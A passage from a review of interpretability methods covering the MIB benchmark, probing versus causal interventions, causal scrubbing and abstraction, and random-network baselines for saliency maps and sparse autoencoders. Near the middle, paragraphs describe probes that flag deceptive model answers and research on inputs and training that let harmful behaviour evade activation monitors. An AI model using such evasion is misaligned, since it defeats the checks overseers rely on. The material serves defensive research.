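Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) responded to this variety with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which standardizes the choices for everyone. The team, which included Sarah Wiegreffe, Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, published it at ICML. It covers four main tasks (choosing "Mary" or "John", arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each sentence comes with set partners for patching. The final tests are private, whereas the ERASER team had released its test sets partly because it did not regard the right scores as settled.

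In the first track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes. The benchmark calculates

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

and plots f against the proportion of connections in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and f = 1, and lower is better. If f were 0.6 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.4 for the larger half, the CPR would be a respectable 1.0, but the CMD would be 0.4. Researchers had previously used "faithfulness" for both ideas. CPR rewards a circuit for doing the task well, even better than the model, while CMD rewards it for behaving like the model.

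As in ERASER, using several sizes keeps the score from depending on a single cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues weighted their five sizes equally, but the area formula gives circuits with up to 1% of the connections only about 1% of the weight, though circuits that small are the easiest to understand.

Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average. The table gives some of the results for "Mary" and "John". Its last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the right connections highest. In that column, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

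| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real patches, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, partner sentence | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

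Real patches did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues ran them on fewer examples because they were slow. Also, patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

The two rows for attribution patching are the most relevant to the old problem. In GPT-2 small, estimating the effect of substituting averages instead of the partner sentence's values made the CMD almost ten times worse. Mueller and colleagues expected something like this, because the benchmark ablates with values from partner sentences. On the known circuit, where the score involves no ablation, averages did slightly better. This is weak evidence because it comes from one specially trained model, but it suggests that part of the gap in GPT-2 small comes from how well a method matches the test. LIME may have had the same advantage in ERASER.

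The second track concerns single concepts inside a model. Suppose a researcher claims that certain features record whether to carry a one in addition. The researcher gives the model "17+25" but replaces the values of those features with their values from "30+47", where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

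Distributed alignment search, which uses the researcher's hypothesis to learn directions in the activations, did best overall. For a city's continent in Gemma 2, it averaged 75% across layers. The best selection of the model's ordinary dimensions, without any learned features, averaged 66%, and the best selection of SAE features averaged 64%. SAE features also failed to beat ordinary dimensions on most of the other tasks. This is a disappointing result for a popular method, though the tests covered only concepts that researchers had already named. In addition problems, no method found good evidence of a carried one in Gemma 2, and the evidence in Llama 3.1 was faint.

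### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP used the benchmark for its 2025 shared task. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from attribution patching and two kinds of integrated gradients with those from a slower method that learns which connections to prune. This raised the CPR for "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 2.30 for real patches.

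Yaniv Nikankin's team, which included Arad and Belinkov, studied how to choose connections once they have been scored. A connection could seem helpful in one sample of sentences and harmful in another, so they drew many samples and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful connections and chose the whole set by optimisation instead of greedily. Their CMD was 0.01 on the Qwen model and 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but the best earlier scores were already that low. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, their CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching.

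The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Their method reached 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen, which is not much better than a random ranking. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on which score was used. The entries also covered different tasks and models, and nobody compared how much compute they used.

In the concept track, Lea Hirlimann's team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search, which raised its average score for the concept of a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any concept, including one the model does not use. The simpler of the Hirlimann team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

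### Ordinary values, unusual combinations

Patching with values from real sentences solves part of the problem with deletion tests. Deleting a word can leave text that nobody would write, but patching replaces a head's output with one the head produces on an ordinary sentence. If each input has a fixed partner sentence that supplies these values, researchers can also compare two circuits without wondering whether the difference comes from the ablation.

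Some of this unfamiliarity remains in circuit scores. To score a circuit, a researcher patches thousands of connections at once, so that the circuit processes one sentence while the rest of the model processes another. Each value is normal, but the combination may never have occurred in training. Training the model on such mixtures, as Hase and colleagues did with deleted words, would change the model that researchers want to explain. It might also teach the model to compensate for missing parts, as dropout may have done in GPT-2.

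The new benchmark is worse at detecting redundancy than the older tests. CPR and CMD both keep the circuit and ablate the rest, but neither removes the circuit to see whether the model can still do the task without it. In the invented example with two groups of heads, the circuit containing only the first group would have an f of 0.95 and look nearly perfect. Comprehensiveness would have caught the same mistake in a list of highlighted words in 2019, and Wang and colleagues had a test for it in circuits by 2022.

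## Who separated what a model encodes from what it uses?

A probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations. For several years, many NLP papers also took high probe accuracy as a sign that the model relied on that property. Between April and June 2020, four papers distinguished these two claims. One showed that models encode information they don't need, and the other three changed activations to find out which information the models used.

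### Information with no use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training sets in which a property could not help a model do its task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense never varied and tracking it could not help the model. They then gave the trained model sentences in the past and present tenses and trained a probe to tell the two apart.

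The probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one recurrent network, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial data, they could also decode properties that they had distributed at random, with no connection to the task.

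They tested only recurrent networks and a simpler model that adds up word vectors, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the inference that a model uses whatever can be decoded from it. The experiment doesn't show which decodable properties a given model uses, so researchers have to test each property separately.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a direct test of whether a model uses a property it encodes. They deleted the property from BERT's representations and checked whether its word predictions got worse.

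1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's last layer of activations.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how accuracy changes.

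Removing a single direction w, scaled to length 1, means calculating

new activation = activation − (activation · w) × w

If a probe separates nouns from verbs along the direction (1, 0), removing that direction changes the activation (3, 1) to (0, 1). The removal must be repeated with new probes because other directions may carry the same distinction.

Removing any directions from an activation might hurt BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results as percentages. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

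| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
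| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can tell fairly well where phrases begin and end, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. The two rows on phrases are enough to show that a probe can find information the model doesn't need for prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, but six points can't establish much about correlation, particularly when the number of removed directions differs so widely.

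The largest effect in the table is also the hardest to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much clearer than the evidence that it uses grammatical relations.

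These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden. Under the same condition, deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy far more on small grammatical words than on nouns. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and in some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

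The layer where removing a property does the most harm can also differ from the layer where a probe detects it best. When the word was hidden from the model, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

Elazar and colleagues warned that their method removes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers sometimes recovered a removed property, presumably from traces that linear probes miss. A probe may also rely on something that correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, and the method would then remove that too.

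### Copying activations between runs

Some NLP researchers had begun to intervene on models' activations before 2020, including Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, who presented *Under the Hood* (2018) at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. They studied how a recurrent language model chooses between "suggests" and "suggest" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". They trained probes to read from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. When the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were often inaccurate as early as the subject. The researchers then used the probes to adjust the activations just after the subject, and the model chose the right verb much more often. The direction a probe had found therefore affected the model's behaviour, at least when the researchers pushed the activations along it.

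Activation patching copies a value the model itself produced, so it doesn't require training a probe first. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper on editing facts, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use in neural networks to two papers from 2020.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were among those who separated what a model encodes from what it uses. Their paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, investigated gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They wanted to know which parts of the model carry this change from the input to the output.

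They took the idea from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Statisticians call aspirin a mediator. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head can play the same role:

- The indirect effect through a neuron is the change in the ratio when the sentence still has "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it has for "man".
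- The direct effect is the change when the sentence has "man" but the neuron keeps its value for "nurse".

Researchers now measure the indirect effect with activation patching. Vig and colleagues used the same approach on attention, with sentences whose pronoun was "she" in one run and "he" in the other. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention of 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. NLP researchers had thus located a behaviour in a few heads by swapping values between runs, two years before researchers found the circuit for "Mary" and "John" in the same model. However, they did not work out how those heads worked together to produce the behaviour.

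In the other BlackboxNLP paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) copied activations for a different purpose, to check whether BERT follows a particular algorithm. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not" the implication runs the other way. A short program can handle such pairs by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

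If a BERT activation stores the relation between the nouns, replacing it with the activation from another pair of sentences should change BERT's answer exactly as changing the relation would change the program's. Geiger and colleagues called this replacement an interchange intervention. They could recover the relation with probes at 34 of the 36 locations they considered, and they ran about seven million interventions at the most promising one. Among 2,678 examples, they found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 in which every intervention gave the answer the program predicted. Groups this large would almost never arise by chance, but the largest contains under 4% of the examples.

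The paper on facts that Nanda credited is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov. Researchers usually call it ROME, after its editing method. Zhang and Nanda later re-examined its noise-based test. Meng and colleagues added a detailed map, by layer and word, of where restoring an activation brought back the right answer. They used this map to choose where to change the model's weights so that the model would state a different fact. They cited Vig and colleagues, and Belinkov had worked on both papers. The misattribution therefore probably began with readers who learned the technique from ROME and didn't follow its references to the earlier work.

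### Testing a whole algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, gave interchange interventions a formal basis. Their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers. Someone suspects that it adds the first two, stores the sum at a location L, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the suspicion is right, the network should return

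(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

If the rest of the network ignored the sum of the first two numbers, a probe could still find it at L, but the swap would leave the answer at 6. If the network's answers match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states the general condition that the algorithm and the network must agree for every input and every intervention on corresponding parts.

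Causal abstraction requires a more specific prediction than the indirect effect, which Vig and colleagues used to measure how much a component matters. The researcher must say what the component represents and what answer each swap should produce. Geiger and colleagues made a similar point about integrated gradients. That method gave high scores to the locations where swaps succeeded in their experiments, but a single score cannot show what information a location holds or what the network combines it with.

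They tried the method on a harder set of inference problems, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A BERT model solved 88% of them and a recurrent network 46%. Probes for the relation between the two sentences' object phrases (such as "bread") succeeded at nearly every place in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few. No real network matched the algorithm on all inputs, so they searched for the largest group of examples on which each network did. These groups were much larger for BERT than for the recurrent network.

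In December 2022, a team at Redwood Research published a method called causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum. It also tests a proposed algorithm by copying activations, but it chooses replacements that should not change the output if the algorithm is right. In the addition example, a researcher could replace the activation at L for (1, 2, 3) with the one from (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2. The answer should stay at 6. The researcher makes such replacements throughout the network, working back to the inputs. Any part that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant receives its activation from a random input. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

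This also tests whether the hypothesis leaves anything out. If the network also used the first number separately, the random replacements would eventually spoil its answers. But a good score means little if the hypothesis is vague. If the hypothesis is only that L depends on the entire input, L's activation can be replaced only with one from the same input, so nothing changes and the score is perfect.

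Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are closely related. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the inserted value comes from a run that already had a value inserted. Causal scrubbing's chains of replacements have the same form. By 2023, several research groups had given different names to largely the same operation.

| Source | Name | What it copies | Question |
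|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | indirect effect | value from a sentence with one word changed | How much of the change passes through this part? |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | interchange intervention | value from any other input | Does this part hold a given variable of the algorithm? |
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | causal tracing | clean value into a noisy run | Where does the model recall this fact? |
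| Redwood Research, 2022 | causal scrubbing | values that should be interchangeable | Does the hypothesis leave out anything important? |

### Interventions can mislead too

ROME's edits worked in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified, which appeared to confirm the tracing results. In 2023, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun tested whether tracing predicts where edits work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced many facts individually, edited them at different layers, and compared the results. The choice of layer greatly affected how well an edit worked, but the tracing result for a fact was almost useless for predicting which layer to edit. They could often change a fact by editing layers that tracing had marked as unimportant.

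A successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override information that another layer supplies. Causal tracing may still be right about where the model recalls facts, because restoring an activation and rewriting a weight are different interventions, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

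Later that year, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a problem with patching itself in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers often patch only one direction in an activation, hoping to change one property and leave the rest alone, but this can go wrong. Suppose a layer outputs two values. The first encodes the subject's grammatical number, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

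| Intervention on a singular sentence | Activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | none |
| Copy the whole activation from a plural sentence | (−1, 0) | none |
| Copy only the part along the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, −1) | changes |

Copying along the diagonal changes the second number, which never varies on ordinary inputs. This creates a connection that the network did not have, making the output depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network keeps the singular or plural information it uses along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small, on the "Mary" and "John" task, and in factual recall. They argued that edits to facts can work in a similar way, which would help explain what Hase's team had found.

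In January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition would count even sensible explanations as illusions. A network might use one number to represent a property while another, unused number happens to vary with it. A method that searches for the best direction could then return a mixture of the two, and the unused part would not make the explanation false. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions in GPT-2 to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions, though they credited the team's paper with advancing the field.

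The two sides disagree more about what counts as an illusion than about the arithmetic. In the example, comparing the diagonal patch with a patch of the whole activation reveals the problem. That comparison seems worth making whichever side is right, although backup components could also make a whole-activation patch look ineffective.

### How powerful may the mapping be?

Probing researchers had spent years on a related problem. A probe with enough capacity might learn grammar from its own training and use the activations only to identify the words in the sentence. Its accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned about grammar, not what the model encoded. Many researchers therefore insisted on simple probes, usually linear ones, and some compared them with probes trained on meaningless labels.

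Other researchers doubted that probes should be kept simple. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the text's grammar than the text itself does. If the aim is to measure how much of that information is present, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead proposed counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts, so that a probe's complexity adds to the total.

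*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity when either is the only standard for judging a probe. A probe that labels every word a noun is as simple as possible but useless, and a very large probe may be accurate for the wrong reason. The paper recommends treating accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and examining the trade-off between them.

Causal abstraction seemed to avoid this dispute because swaps, unlike probes, change what the model does. But to swap a property spread over many neurons, a researcher first has to find it. *Causal Abstraction* describes a procedure in which the researcher uses a reversible function to translate the activations into new variables, swaps one of them, and translates the result back with the function's inverse. Distributed alignment search, which did best on concepts in the 2025 benchmark, uses a linear function,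 although the definition doesn't require one.

Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel examined what happens without that limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some function maps one onto the other. Roughly speaking, different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough function can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and convert the result into an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. With their functions, every swap on the "Mary" and "John" task produced the required answer, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

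Pimentel and Saphra had both helped write *Pareto Probing* five years earlier, so the old argument reached the new method partly through one of the same people. The argument is more damaging to the new method. Someone who suspects that a probe has learned the task itself can check with an intervention, as Elazar and colleagues did, but an intervention that uses too powerful a translation function has the same fault and cannot reveal it.

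Allowing only linear functions prevents the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If a model stores some property in a non-linear form, a linear search will miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Reporting results for several levels of complexity, as *Pareto Probing* recommended for probes, would at least show how much a finding depends on that choice.

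### When is correlation enough?

Some uses of probes do not require the model to rely on the property. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt wanted to find out whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, even when its answers are wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. A linear probe gives each copy a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises

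(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method needs no correct answers for training. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation for each kind of copy so that the probe cannot just detect the added word. On average over six models, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

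Contrast-consistent search looks for truth in a model's representations. Requiring the model to use that information could exclude the most interesting case, in which a model represents the truth but states something else. It is harder to tell whether the probe has found truth at all, because other properties can also satisfy its formula. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that many arbitrary features satisfy it equally well. When they added a character's opinion to the prompts, the probe could track that opinion instead of the right answer. Probing researchers had already warned that a classifier may rely on anything that accompanies the intended label, and contrast-consistent search has no labels to rule such features out.

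Developers who want to monitor a model also care mainly about prediction. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to recognise deceptive answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The researchers still judged them too weak to serve as a robust defence. Such a probe can be useful even if the activations it reads have no influence on the deception.

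The correlation has to hold where the probe will be used, but deployment may differ from the test set, and someone may deliberately try to break the correlation. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would produce harmful behaviour while making the activations look harmless to a monitor, and often found them. Training a model to avoid setting off a probe could have a similar result, because the model might lose the activation the probe detects but keep the behaviour. Evidence that the behaviour depends on what the probe reads would give some reason to expect the correlation to hold under such pressure. Results from amnesic probing suggest that this evidence would not be a guarantee, because later layers can recover a property after it has been removed.

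Anyone who wants to repair a model needs causal evidence from the start. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's probe on GPT-2 small could help pick out sentences for a person to check, but removing the feature that best identified the failures did not fix them.

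## Did tests against random models and simple baselines carry over?

A probe's accuracy and an SAE feature's label are both hard to judge without a baseline. One option is to run the same method on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method explains that network just as well as the trained one, its explanations of the trained network are not evidence about what training produced.

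Suppose 80 of every 100 features from a trained model look meaningful. That would be impressive if an untrained copy gave 5, but not if it also gave 80. In that case, the features might still describe something real, such as which words are in the text, but they couldn't be attributed to training. Researchers have used several versions of this test, which randomise different things.

| Test | What is random | What a good score on the random version means |
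|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | the model's weights | the score does not depend on training |
| Control task | the labels given to a probe | the probe can succeed by memorising |
| Partly random SAE | the SAE's directions or its encoder | the score does not depend on everything the SAE learned |

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recalculated the saliency maps after each step.

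Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. People had probably found these maps convincing partly because an outline of a bird is a plausible explanation of the answer "bird".

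In the gradient-times-input and integrated gradients maps, the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original maps. An invented example with four pixels of a handwritten digit shows how this can happen.

| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
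| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Trained gradient × pixel | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Random gradient × pixel | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Someone who looks only at the size of the scores will see the digit in both maps, because the background pixels are zero and multiplying any gradient by zero gives a score of zero.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the labels were shuffled.

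### Labels that mean nothing

By 2018, NLP researchers were already comparing probes on trained models with probes on random ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained model and randomised the labels instead, to detect probes that had learned the task themselves.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "run" as a determiner. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

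selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on ELMo, a recurrent language model that was popular before BERT. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

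The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise most of a set of meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% vs. 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which would help a probe with both tasks.

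That explanation also suggests a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. If a model represents word identity clearly, any probe has most of what it needs to memorise random labels, so low selectivity may partly reflect the model.

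Control tasks did carry over. Barez and colleagues teach them in their survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the reasoning a state came from. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

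### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, in papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. That year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the first comparison with a random network, using single-layer transformers, and found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained networks from random ones.

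Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested much larger networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They also ran the trained models with a new random vector in place of each occurrence of a word.

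A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature. It then used that description to judge whether the marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. At the smallest Pythia size, features from random networks scored relatively poorly, in line with Bricken's result. At the largest, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Only the runs with inconsistent word vectors scored close to chance.

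The features themselves were different, though. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe because it responds to a single word, and it doesn't depend on the word's meaning.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but generally stayed low in random ones. Some features of the trained model responded to many different words and were still easy to describe, which suggests that they responded to a meaning rather than to particular words. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is weak evidence that SAEs have learned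 something from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from one.

### Why a random network still has structure

A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives ordinary text. Any passage contains only a few of the many words and topics it might have contained. Let z be a long list of possible features, nearly all of them zero, and suppose a matrix D packs them into a shorter vector x = Dz. A random weight matrix W then produces

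Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The new vector combines the same few active features, and only their directions have changed. An SAE may therefore find them after the random step as well as before it.

This argument is not exact for real networks, because they also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure of their input and sometimes seemed to increase it. They did not settle whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers. The residual stream probably also helps preserve this structure, since each layer adds to a word's initial vector without erasing it.

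So an SAE on a random network may describe the text correctly, but it would be a mistake to present what it finds as something the model learned. In chess, by contrast, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its rare items, such as uncommon words, already correspond to concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the same way.

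Other measures separate trained from random language models quite well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the ordinary dimensions of a transformer, without training an SAE. None of the 175 features it sought reached the required score in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs trained in the same way on a small language model and on a random copy. A measure of how the SAE's dictionary directions are arranged stayed close to its minimum for the random copy and rose above it for the trained model in all ten layers tested. The difference is clear but comes from a single pair of models.

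A comparison can also mislead in the other direction. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark on which a random model's features scored higher than a trained model's. The benchmark measured how much removing features disturbed a probe, relative to the probe's original accuracy. Probes on the random model started out much less accurate, so the benchmark's developers warned against reading much into the result.

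### Dictionaries that barely learn

An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, mostly Gemma 2 2B, but froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest of the SAE as usual.

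The table shows some of their results. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE recovers. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single SAE feature. Editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The reconstruction figures come from a different type of SAE than those in the other two rows.

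| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most worrying because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Finding one good feature is therefore weak evidence that the whole dictionary is good. Full training did clearly help with reconstruction and editing.

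A third version did much better, and Korznikov and colleagues rely on it for their claim that random baselines match trained SAEs. Here the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This SAE scored 0.79 on reconstruction, 0.88 on interpretability compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, and up to 0.78 on editing. But a direction at that limit is

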